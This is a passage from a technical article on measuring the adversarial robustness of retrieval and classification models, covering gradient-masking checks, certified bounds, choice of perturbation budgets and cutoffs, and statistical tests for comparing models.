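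These shares are based on the assumptions that every mistake does equal harm and that attacks hit queries at random. An attacker could do serious damage with far fewer altered photographs by waiting until a wrong position would send a vehicle off its route. This strengthens the case for a defended model even where attacks are rare.

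## How can we tell that a small gap is real?

Because a search can miss harmful changes, the score measured under attack, U_K(ε), is only an upper bound on the true attacked score. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can break a query, so the share of queries with a certificate, L_K(ε), is a lower bound:

L_K(ε) ≤ A_K(ε) ≤ U_K(ε)

The true gap lies between A_K(0) − U_K(ε) and A_K(0) − L_K(ε). Suppose a model scores 80% on clean data, an attack lowers the score to 70% (U_K(ε)), and certificates guarantee 45% (L_K(ε)). The gap is then between 10 and 35 points. Reporting only the attack result would put the gap at 10 points, the smallest value it could have.

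### Checks on the attack

Gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because the attack's optimiser fails on it, often leaves traces in the measured scores. An evaluator can look for them in several ways:

- Give the attack more steps and more random starting points. If the score keeps falling, the search had not finished. If the score stays level, that search has probably gone as far as it can, though another kind might go further.
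- Raise ε until the attacker can do almost anything. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so that all queries get the same ranking. At 255/255, they can replace any picture with any other. If the score is still well above zero, the search is failing.
- Check that the score never rises with ε, since a rise is a sign of a weak attack.
- Compare the white-box attack with transfer attacks and with attacks that use no gradients. Someone with full access could use those changes too, so a white-box attack that does less damage than they do is too weak.
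- Run several attacks and count a query as broken if any of them breaks it. If two attacks each break a different half of the queries, both report a score of 50%, but the true score is zero.

Combining attacks helps because no single attack is best in every setting. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the norm and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, a curve called the lower envelope, and ranked each attack by the area between its own curve and the envelope. The ranking changed with the dataset, the norm, the computing cost and whether the model was adversarially trained.

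Three recent studies of image classifiers report curves that call for these checks.

### Ballots that become readable again

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They ran APGD with two losses on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, each a grey image of 40 × 50 pixels. The first loss, cross-entropy, is the usual training loss and depends on the probabilities that the network gives to "marked" and "blank". The second uses the difference between the two raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for three models trained on data that included borderline marks.

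| Model | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16 | Score difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20 | Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear classifier | Cross-entropy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |
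| Linear classifier | Score difference | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy results cannot reflect the models' true robustness. VGG-16 fails completely at 64/255 but appears to recover at 255/255, a budget large enough to replace a blank bubble with a filled one. ResNet-20 appears more robust as the budget grows, but the other loss brings its accuracy to zero at the smallest budget tested.

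Mahmood and colleagues trace the problem to rounding. For one marked image, ResNet-20 gave "marked" a score of 49.2 and "blank" a score of −48.6. The probability of "blank" should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Rounding makes them identical, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. Taking the difference between the raw scores avoids the problem because it skips the step where the rounding occurs.

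The rounding may also explain why VGG-16 recovers only at the largest budget. APGD's step size grows with the budget, so at 255/255 it may have jumped straight to images where one probability rounds to zero.

These networks had no defence, although researchers usually look for gradient masking in models that do. The most extreme case is a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks. In a separate test, its gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 100% at every budget, including 255/255. When the attack used the score difference instead, accuracy was 92.1% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255.

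The same failure could affect retrieval if an attack reuses a training loss that converts similarities into probabilities. Such losses often divide the similarities by a small number, such as 0.01, before taking exponentials. A lead of 0.9 in cosine similarity then becomes a factor of e⁻⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which is also too small for ordinary 32-bit precision. Attacks that use differences in distance directly avoid this problem.

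A curve can be flat even when the attack is working. The linear classifier stays at about 50% from 4/255 to 32/255 under both losses because all the blank bubbles fail at 4/255, while nearly all the marked ones fail only between 32/255 and 64/255. A single full gradient step is already the best attack on a linear model, so a better search would not find more failures.

### A success rate that hardly moves

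*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on seven image classifiers, using four sets of medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays). The average success rate barely changed as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. For convolutional networks, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% in white-box attacks and between 75.5% and 79.0% in transfer attacks. For vision transformers, the ranges were 99.5% to 100% (white-box) and 91.4% to 92.8% (transfer).

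Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of the size of the change. Across 3,500 combinations of model, dataset, attack and budget, the correlation between the success rate and the ℓ2 length of the change was 0.03. They recommend reporting measures of image quality alongside the success rate.

A simpler explanation is that the classifiers were often wrong before anyone attacked them. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and did not train them further on medical images. They also counted every misclassified input as a success, including any that the network already got wrong, and they give no clean accuracy. If a share e of the inputs is wrong when clean and the attack breaks a share s of the rest, this method gives

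measured success = e + (1 − e)s

Suppose e is 75%. A measured rate of 75.5% then means the attack broke only 2% of the inputs that were right, and 79% means it broke 16%. An eightfold rise in real success would therefore look small, because the measured rate would rise by only 3.5 percentage points.

Saturation could also flatten the curves, if nearly all inputs had critical radii below 2/255. This is plausible for the white-box attacks, since a budget of 1/255 ruined place recognition. It fits the transfer attacks less well. In the sweep by Yuan and colleagues, transfer success rose from 4% at 4/255 to 80% at 32/255. Here, about a fifth to a quarter of the inputs survived attacks transferred between convolutional networks at every budget. Six of the seven attacks had nearly the same average transfer success, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although one of the six takes only a single step. The seventh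 averaged 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the networks in a family, apparently including the one under test, so this is not a pure transfer result.

Running the same evaluation at ε = 0 would show whether the flat curves mainly measure clean errors, which they do if the "success rate" is already near 75% without any attack. In that case, the curves overstate what the attacks achieved, whereas gradient masking understates it.

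### Robustness that other attacks remove

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same small network on CIFAR-10. In supervised training, the network learns from the correct label of each image. In the paper's version of reinforcement learning, the network guesses a label at random, partly according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward if the guess is right. Clean accuracy was 90.74% with supervised training and 88.50% with reinforcement learning. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 7, accuracy fell to 5.00% and 55.77%, respectively.

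A budget of 7 is very large for such small images. Spread evenly, it allows each of the 3,072 values to change by about 32 brightness steps. Zou and colleagues attribute the result to the gradients. In the supervised network, successive steps of the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the other network, the similarity was low or even negative, at around −0.2, so steps partly undid each other. Its gradients were also smaller. They see this as a useful layer of defence, because an attacker has to do more than run standard PGD.

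Their other tests suggest that most of the robustness is gradient masking. Changes computed on the supervised network, with the same budget of 7, reduced the reinforcement-learning network's score to 8.29%. An attack computed without access to the tested network should not do more damage than one with full access to it. APGD left scores of 16.71% with reinforcement learning and 15.42% with supervised training. Square Attack, which alters random square patches and uses no gradients, left 11.96% and 11.6%, respectively.

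The paper's ℓ∞ results give another check, which needs no further experiments. If no value changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the whole change is at most ε√3,072. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 therefore keeps the ℓ2 length below 3.48, and every change found under it is also allowed at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. At 16/255, the reinforcement-learning network kept 4.18%, so its true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 cannot be higher than that. The direct ℓ2 attack had left 65.52%. Applying this to every budget, and assuming that the networks were the same in both tests, gives these upper bounds on accuracy, in per cent:

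| ℓ2 budget | Supervised, ℓ2 attack | Supervised, best of both | Reinforcement, ℓ2 attack | Reinforcement, best of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25.37 | 25.37 | 70.11 | 49.28 |
| 2.0 | 17.59 | 13.35 | 69.05 | 15.76 |
| 3.5 | 14.26 | 0.29 | 65.52 | 4.18 |
| 7.0 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 55.77 | 4.18 |

The advantage of reinforcement learning falls from about 51 points to 2 points at a budget of 2, and to 4 points at larger budgets. It is still 24 points at a budget of 1, but a better ℓ2 attack might reduce that as well. The supervised network's scores were also too high, so the original attack was weak against both networks.

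Zou and colleagues accept much of this. They write that harmful changes still exist and that reinforcement learning only makes them harder to find. They also prove a limit on how much PGD can reduce the correct label's lead, but this limit depends on how far PGD's path gets from the original image, and a different attack could follow a better path.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more convincing benefit. The resulting network scored 32.41% under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training, and 30.88% under changes transferred from the ordinary supervised network, compared with 9.53%. Neither attack uses the tested network's gradients, so unstable gradients cannot fully explain the benefit.

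A similar caution applies to their larger networks. A pretrained, undefended ResNet-18 kept 67.61% accuracy at the same ℓ2 budget of 7, and the researchers attribute such scores to the network's design. But perturbations computed on an adversarially trained version of the network reduced its accuracy to 58.02%, so here too a transfer attack outperformed the direct one.

### Search effort is a second budget

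An attack on text has to choose among a vast number of possible edits, so its result depends on how many it tries as well as on how many it may make. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited irrelevant passages until they ranked first among 8.8 million for a given query. This is a promotion attack. At each step, the search makes many altered versions of a passage by inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words, then keeps those with the highest scores. The researchers compared an ordinary retriever with one that they had trained to resist this kind of edit:

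| Search | Most edits allowed | Versions tried per step | Success, ordinary retriever | Success, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 128 | 64 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Stronger | 512 | 256 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The attack succeeded almost eight times as often on the ordinary retriever as on the trained one under the weaker search, but only 1.3 times as often under the stronger search. Tamber and colleagues warn that a small search gives a false sense of robustness. Their two settings differ in both the number of edits allowed and the thoroughness of the search, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Running the wider search with a limit of 128 edits would separate them.

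Training can also have a real benefit even when attacks with a generous budget have a high success rate. In the stronger search, attacks took an average of 63 edits against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one, counting each failed attack as 512. Training therefore made attacks about four times as long, though it rarely prevented them from succeeding.

The benefit shrinks when the attacker can choose among several methods. The researchers also tried HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to pick words or word fragments to replace. This table shows the success rate, with the average number of edits in brackets. The reranker is a model that reads the query and a passage together to re-sort a short list of results.

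| Model | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on character and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Character and word edits | 99.7% (63) | 78.0% (263) |
| Retriever | HotFlip | 100% (16) | 100% (24) |
| Reranker | Character and word edits | 94.2% (122) | 30.2% (450) |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 97.9% (62) | 92.1% (168) |

If we tested the trained reranker with only character and word edits, we would measure a 30% attack success rate, while HotFlip succeeds 92% of the time. Edit counts are not strictly comparable between the attacks, since replacing a whole word changes more than replacing one letter. HotFlip also requires access to the model's parameters, so the lower success rate could be the relevant one for an attacker without that access.

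The number of steps plays the same role in attacks on images, as in the one by Yuan and colleagues. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore include computing time in the attacker's budget, so a slow attack must be more effective to make up for its extra time.

### Aiming at the right cutoff

An attack that aims at first place gives a misleadingly high R@10, because it tries to bring only one wrong item ahead of the correct one, not ten. For a given cutoff, the natural quantity to maximise is

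distance to the correct item − distance to the K-th nearest wrong item

which is positive exactly when the correct item has left the top K, if there is only one correct item. Suppose an attacker has two possible changes within the budget, and the query ends up at these distances:

| | Correct item | Nearest wrong item | Tenth-nearest wrong item | Objective for K = 1 | Objective for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
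| Change A | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Change B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An attack optimized for K = 1 picks change A, which brings one wrong item very close but leaves the correct item in the top ten, where change B would have pushed it out. If the evaluator then computes R@10 from the same attacked lists, the query is counted as withstanding the attack, even though its radius r_10 is within the budget.

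The attack's stopping rule has a similar effect. Many attacks that search for the smallest harmful change stop as soon as the top answer is wrong. For top-5 accuracy, the attack should continue until the right label is out of the top five (a top-5 miss). In Tursynbek and colleagues' experiments on small images, even changes aimed at the top three rarely removed the right label from the top five.

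Attacks designed for K = 10 have the opposite weakness. If the correct item can be pushed out of first place but not out of the top ten, they may waste effort on the harder goal. An evaluator who wants scores at several cutoffs should run an attack for each one, then keep the worst rank that the correct item reached in any run. Otherwise, a large gap at K = 1 and a small gap at K = 10 could reflect the cutoff the attack was designed for as much as the model's robustness.

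### What a certificate can guarantee

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound for classifiers of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and labels each one with the original network. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by how often they occurred. A small change to the image can shift these frequencies only by a limited amount, regardless of the network's internal workings.

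*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* works out that limit for a label's place in the top k. Let p be the correct label's share of the noisy copies and p_(k) the share of the k-th most frequent wrong label. The correct label is certain to stay in the top k under any change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_(k))]

Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct label has a share of 30%, and the most frequent wrong labels have 40%, 10% and 5%. The correct label is not in first place, so its radius at k = 1 is zero. An attacker can push it out of the top three only by getting three wrong labels above it, so at k = 3 the formula compares 30% with the third wrong label's 5% and gives a radius of 0.28.

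The full theorem can sometimes guarantee more by considering wrong labels in groups. Take the t least frequent of the k leading wrong labels, and let s_t be their combined share. As long as the correct label's share is larger than the group's average, at least one of the group must rank below it. This gives a radius R_t that solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R_t/σ) = (1/t) Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R_t/σ)

and the certified radius is the largest R_t for t = 1 to k. In the example, groups of two and three give 0.26 and 0.13, so the single label's 0.28 stands.

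The paper estimates the shares from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and uses cautious bounds that hold with at least 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.5, the guaranteed ImageNet accuracy ranges from 46.6% for the top label to 62.8% for the top five. Apart from a small chance of estimation error, no attack within that budget can bring the smoothed classifier's accuracy below these figures.

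The guarantee covers only small changes. Even if all 100,000 copies got the correct label, the bounds would certify first place only up to an ℓ2 length of about 1.8. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step gives a length of 1.5, and changing them by four steps gives 6.1. We therefore could not infer anything about the true score from a certified score of zero at 4/255.

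The theorem is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger ℓ2 radius from the label shares alone. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so to get both bounds on the same score, an evaluator has to attack the smoothed version with its noise included.

#### Certificates for retrieval

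For image retrieval, *RetrievalGuard* smooths the embedding instead of the label. If every embedding has length 1, averaging it over Gaussian noise ensures that an input change of ℓ2 length ε moves the average by at most Lε, with

L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8/σ

If the query's embedding must move a distance d before a wrong item ties with the correct one, the wrong item cannot rank above it while the change to the query stays within a radius of d/L. With σ = 0.5, L is about 1.6, so if d is 0.2, the guaranteed radius is about 0.125. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that size alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

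Certified R@1 at budget ε is the share of queries for which every wrong item's radius is larger than ε. The nearest wrong item usually determines whether a query counts, so a crowded gallery lowers both certified and attacked scores. The calculation extends to other cutoffs when a query has one correct item. K wrong items must overtake that item to push it out of the top K, so the K-th smallest of these radii is a lower bound on r_K.

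*RobustMask*, from December 2025, hides randomly chosen words, since adding Gaussian noise to words makes no sense, and combines the ranker's judgements on the masked copies. Suppose a document has 100 words, each copy keeps ten of them, and an attacker replaces five words. About 58% of the copies then contain none of the replaced words, so the attack can change the ranker's judgement on at most 42% of copies. If the original document beats the tenth-ranked document on 5% of copies, the altered version can beat it on at most 47%, which is less than a majority, so it stays out of the top ten.

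This certificate concerns promotion, so it gives an upper bound on the success rate P_K(ε), and a promotion attack gives a lower bound. A demotion attack on the same ranker measures a different quantity, so its result cannot serve as the lower bound.

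## What should a robustness report contain?

Silva and colleagues published attack success rates without clean scores, so readers cannot calculate either gap. Kira and colleagues published both scores but computed each on a different set of queries, which makes their gaps uncertain. A good report gives enough detail about budgets, cutoffs, queries and attacked inputs for someone else to recalculate the gap. This advice applies to demotion attacks on queries. For promotion attacks, the report should give the share of queries with the attacker's item in the top K before and after the attack.

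### Budgets that catch the fall

The first budget should be ε = 0, run with the same code, queries and gallery as the attacks. Calculating either gap requires this clean score, and without it a reader may blame the attack for errors that the model makes anyway.

The next budgets have to be close enough together to show where the score falls. Kira and colleagues used 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, but the scores of their two original models had already fallen to 0.2% or less at 1/255, the smallest of these, so the results cannot show which model is harder to attack.

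The right spacing also depends on the attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, tested a system that ranks pictures by how likely they are to come from a particular image generator. The attacker alters the generator's pictures to push them down the ranking. These are the average precisions at four budgets:

| Attack | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
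|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred from another model | 0.9998 | 0.9951 | 0.9769 | 0.8907 | 0.7819 |
| White-box | 0.9995 | 0.0880 | 0.0778 | 0.0755 | 0.0746 |

The four budgets show the decline well for the transfer attack but not at all for the white-box attack. A simple rule is to add a budget between any two neighbouring budgets where the score drops by more than, say, 30 points.

This rule runs into a limit below 1/255 because ordinary image files store whole brightness steps, so a change of less than half a step disappears when the evaluator saves the picture. Feeding unrounded values straight into the network avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to attackers who can do the same. An ℓ2 budget also leaves plenty of room for small perturbations that survive rounding. Changing only 1,000 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by one step gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.12,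 compared with 1.5 for changing every value.

Robust models may need larger budgets than ordinary ones. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measures budgets by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On ImageNet, it uses budgets of 10 and 20 for ordinary classifiers. For an adversarially trained classifier, it uses 20 and 255, so that attacks don't almost always fail or almost always succeed. It compares ordinary and robust classifiers at the shared budget of 20 and uses the budget of 255 only to describe the robust model.

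The grid should also include one very large budget to check that the attack works. Kira and colleagues used about 32/255, and R@1 fell to zero, as it should.

Each ε needs a norm, a unit and the stage at which it applies, such as "ℓ∞, 4/255, on pixels from 0 to 1 before normalisation". For sound, the signal-to-noise ratio is also useful. Torp and colleagues allowed each value of a waveform to change by up to 0.0025. On average, the recording was 31.6 decibels stronger than the added noise in a collection of everyday sounds, but only 28.1 decibels stronger in a collection of city sounds. The noise in the second collection was more than twice as powerful relative to the recording, at the same ε.

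### Cutoffs that match the use

The main cutoff, K, should be the number of results that a person or system will use. For a robot that estimates its position from the best match, K is 1. For a page that shows ten results, K is 10, and for a search engine that passes a hundred candidates to a second model to rerank, K is 100. Torp and colleagues chose K = 1, 5 and 10 partly because these cutoffs are standard and partly because audio systems that feed search results to a language model typically use only a few.

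A report should include K = 1 and at least one larger cutoff, even if the system uses only one of them. R@1 drops first under small budgets, and the larger cutoff shows whether the correct item stayed near the top. The attack has to target each reported cutoff, or the scores at larger K will overstate robustness.

A report should state the gallery size and the number of correct items per query alongside K, because they determine the score that a random ranking would get. Torp and colleagues rank against the full gallery, but they started one of their attacks from 100 recordings per dataset. If the gallery had held only those 100 recordings, a random ranking would have put the correct one in the top ten 10% of the time.

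The paper's untargeted success rates count only queries that were correct at cutoff K before the attack, so the denominator changes with K. For one model and attack, success rose from 81.8% at K = 1 to 96.7% at K = 10. The paper gives no clean recall for its retrieval tests, so 81.8% could mean 818 of 1,000 queries or 9 of 11. Reporting the number of queries behind each rate would remove this ambiguity.

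### A table of budgets and cutoffs

The results fit in one table with a row for each budget and a column for each cutoff. Here is an invented example for a product search with 50,000 photographs, 1,000 queries and one correct product per query. The attack is white-box with an ℓ∞ budget. Scores are in per cent, and gaps are in percentage points with the relative gap in brackets.

| ε (out of 255) | R@1 | R@10 | R@100 | Gap, K = 1 | Gap, K = 10 | Gap, K = 100 |
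|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 76.0 | 93.0 | 21.0 (34%) | 8.0 (10%) | 2.0 (2%) |
| 2 | 20.0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 42.0 (68%) | 26.0 (31%) | 7.0 (7%) |
| 4 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 | 57.0 (92%) | 60.0 (71%) | 25.0 (26%) |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 61.5 (99%) | 80.0 (95%) | 64.0 (67%) |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.0 (100%) | 84.0 (100%) | 95.0 (100%) |

The row for ε = 2 means that if an attacker can change every colour value by two steps, the right product comes first for 20% of queries, down from 62%. It is in the first ten for 58%, down from 84%, and in the first hundred for 88%, down from 95%. A second model that re-sorts the top hundred could still find most of the right products, provided the attack does not also work on it. R@10 drops by 34 points between ε = 2 and ε = 4, so a run at ε = 3 would be worth adding.

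In the same row, R@10 under attack is 38 points higher than R@1, so the right product was in places 2 to 10 for 38% of queries after the attack. The share that moved there from first place could be anything from 16% to 38%, because 22% of queries already had the product in those places before the attack. Some of these may have stayed there, and others may have dropped out of the top ten.

Readers can determine the figure only from the rank of each query before and after the attack. A file with those ranks is small, and it also lets readers calculate scores at other cutoffs, compute MRR and run the statistical tests described below.

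### Measuring the inputs after the attack

A bug may cause an attack to exceed its budget, and saving the image may remove part of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues therefore saved every attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file and computed all scores from the saved files. They also measured the largest change in each of the 6,400 files and found that all were within budget.

In one evaluation, PGD ran for 30 steps at each budget, starting from the solution for the next smaller budget. With this warm start, the larger attack begins with the score drop the smaller one achieved. Later steps can still weaken the attack, so the evaluator should also keep the strongest perturbation found so far. A few random starts are still useful in case the smaller attack led the search to a poor local optimum.

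The study also states the chance level. Each test ranked 100 altered pictures from the generator among 700 unaltered pictures from elsewhere, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.125. The white-box attack at 8/255 lowered the system's average precision to 0.075. Without the chance level, a reader might think the system had kept a little of its ability, when it actually ranked the generator's pictures lower than a random ranking would.

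The report should also say how many of the saved attacked images are identical to the originals. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered photographs to change how confident a model was in its answer without changing the answer. They checked 120,000 attacked images with a budget of 8/255. No change exceeded the budget, but 7,370 images (6.1%) were identical to the originals. In 328 cases the search had found no useful change, and in the other 7,042 rounding had erased the change. In a retrieval test, such queries would count as surviving the attack if the model got them right when clean, even though it had seen only the original image.

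Khanmohammadi and colleagues also measured how different the pictures look. LPIPS estimates this from the features of a neural network, with 0 for identical pictures. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical pictures. They put the attack next to two harmless edits:

| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
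| Attack with a budget of 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The familiar edits help readers judge how large the numbers are. The researchers call the attack small but not invisible, because someone looking closely can see the change in some of the pictures.

No single measure of visibility can replace ε. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues compared their transfer attack with one that adjusts the picture's frequency bands. The second attack's average squared change per pixel was about five times as large, but its LPIPS was lower (0.076 versus 0.108). Which attack was less visible therefore depends on the measure, although the comparison is rough because they tested the two attacks on different sets of generators.

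### How many queries are enough?

Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often attack only a sample of queries. Kira and colleagues estimate that a 20-step attack on all 27,592 queries in the Nordland railway dataset would take 6.6 hours for a single model and budget. At that speed, 1,000 queries take about 14 minutes.

If a share p of n independently chosen queries succeeds, the 95% margin of error is about

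1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score near 50%, this formula gives a margin of ±3.1 points with 1,000 queries and ±9.8 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. The formula is unreliable near zero, and at a score of exactly zero it gives no margin. If none of 1,000 queries survives, the true score could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Clean and attacked scores should come from the same queries. In the product-search example, R@10 falls from 84% to 76% at ε = 1. If both scores come from the same 1,000 queries, and a query that fails when clean also counts as failing under attack, the gap is the share of queries that the attack causes to fail, with a margin of ±1.7 points. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be ±3.5 points, because one sample might contain easier queries. Evaluators who report a clean score on the full test set should also report the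 clean score on the attacked sample.

The way the system processes each query must match too. SuperVLAD normally lets the images in a batch influence each other's embeddings, so an attack's success could depend on which other images are in the batch. Kira and colleagues avoided this in their tests by embedding each image separately.

The margins above also assume that the queries are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video, or five captions of one photograph, tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 such queries provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Kira and colleagues spread their sample evenly over each list of queries, which on Nordland means about every 28th frame. A frame's correct answers lie within ten frames of its own position, so no two attacked queries share a correct answer.

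### Is the difference between two models real?

Two models can have overlapping margins of error and still differ clearly, if they were tested on the same queries. Let b be the number of queries that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. Queries on which both succeed or both fail do not help to separate the models. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did:

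p = 2 Σ_{i=0..min(b,c)} C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.)

Kira and colleagues used this paired test to compare two versions of their anchored training, one that protects the correct image that is hardest to match and one that protects the easiest. On the 607 queries of SPED at 4/255, R@1 was 22.4% (136 correct queries) for the first and 20.1% (122) for the second. If the scores had come from separate samples, the difference of 2.3 points would have been within its margin of ±4.6. The paired test gave a p-value of at most 0.016. With a lead of 14 queries, that is possible only if the models disagreed on no more than about 30 of the 607, for example if only the first was correct on 22 and only the second on 8.

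McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each query, so it suits R@K but not MRR, nDCG or average precision. For those, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test queries, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two models' scores on it. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare average precision on pictures altered by compression and other ordinary edits. When queries come in groups, such as captions of one photograph, evaluators should draw whole groups.

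The more comparisons a table contains, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. If an evaluator compares two equally good models in 20 cells, on average one cell will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore choose the most important budget and cutoff before running the test.

None of these tests covers the random variation that comes from training a model or starting an attack. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests payment-fraud detectors, repeats its experiments with three random seeds. On one set of card payments, the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score similar to average precision, fell from 0.683 ± 0.189 to 0.598 ± 0.262 under attack. The relative drop is 12.5%, but the absolute drop of 0.085 is less than half of either spread. The attack might still lower the score by a similar amount for each seed,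 if seeds with high clean scores also have high attacked scores. Averages cannot show this, so the report should list the drop for each seed.

Kira and colleagues had clearer evidence that protecting the hardest image helped. Doing so raised their robust validation score by 5.2 points, while training the same version with another seed changed that score by at most 1.1 points.

A report should also list the settings the evaluator tried but did not use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give the values they tested for each setting, the value they chose and the reason. For example, they tried 5, 15, 30 and 60 attack steps and used 15 for their main results. This helps readers see whether the evaluator picked the settings that produced the most striking gap.

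### One standard budget or a whole curve?

Classifier research has long relied on single budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, plus an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. These values came from earlier work, which chose them so that the perturbations should not change an image's correct label.

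A fixed budget made results from many laboratories comparable, and by the time of the 2021 paper the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations. Its maintainers run the tests themselves with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each attack tries only the images that the previous ones failed to break, which saves time. For almost all the models, robustness measured with AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported.

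In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* described RobustBench as still reporting accuracy at fixed budgets with AutoAttack. The paper argues for whole curves instead, partly because a failed attack can look like real robustness when the score is measured at only one budget. In an example from the RobustBench paper, AutoAttack left one model with an accuracy of 18.5%, but repeating one of its four attacks from 30 random starts lowered this to 7.4%. A curve might not have exposed the weakness of that attack, but it offers more chances to notice a weak attack, for example if the score rises with ε or stays high at a huge budget.

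For retrieval, a more basic problem with a single budget is that many models can score zero. The original SuperVLAD and BoQ both do at 4/255, as would any other model whose radii are all below that. A leaderboard at that budget could rank defended models, but nearly all undefended ones would tie. It also wouldn't show whether the curves of two defences cross.

Testing several budgets instead of one takes less extra computation than it might seem, because a query that fails at one budget also fails at every larger one and can be left out of later runs. In the product-search example, an attack on R@1 at a single budget has to try the 620 queries that the model gets right on clean inputs. Covering all five budgets takes 620 + 410 + 200 + 50 + 5 = 1,285 attempts, about twice as many. The saving is smaller for robust models, because more of their queries have to be tried again at the next budget.

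A report can combine the two approaches by including the standard budget in the grid. Readers can then compare that row with results in other papers and use the remaining rows to see whether the order of the models depends on the budget.
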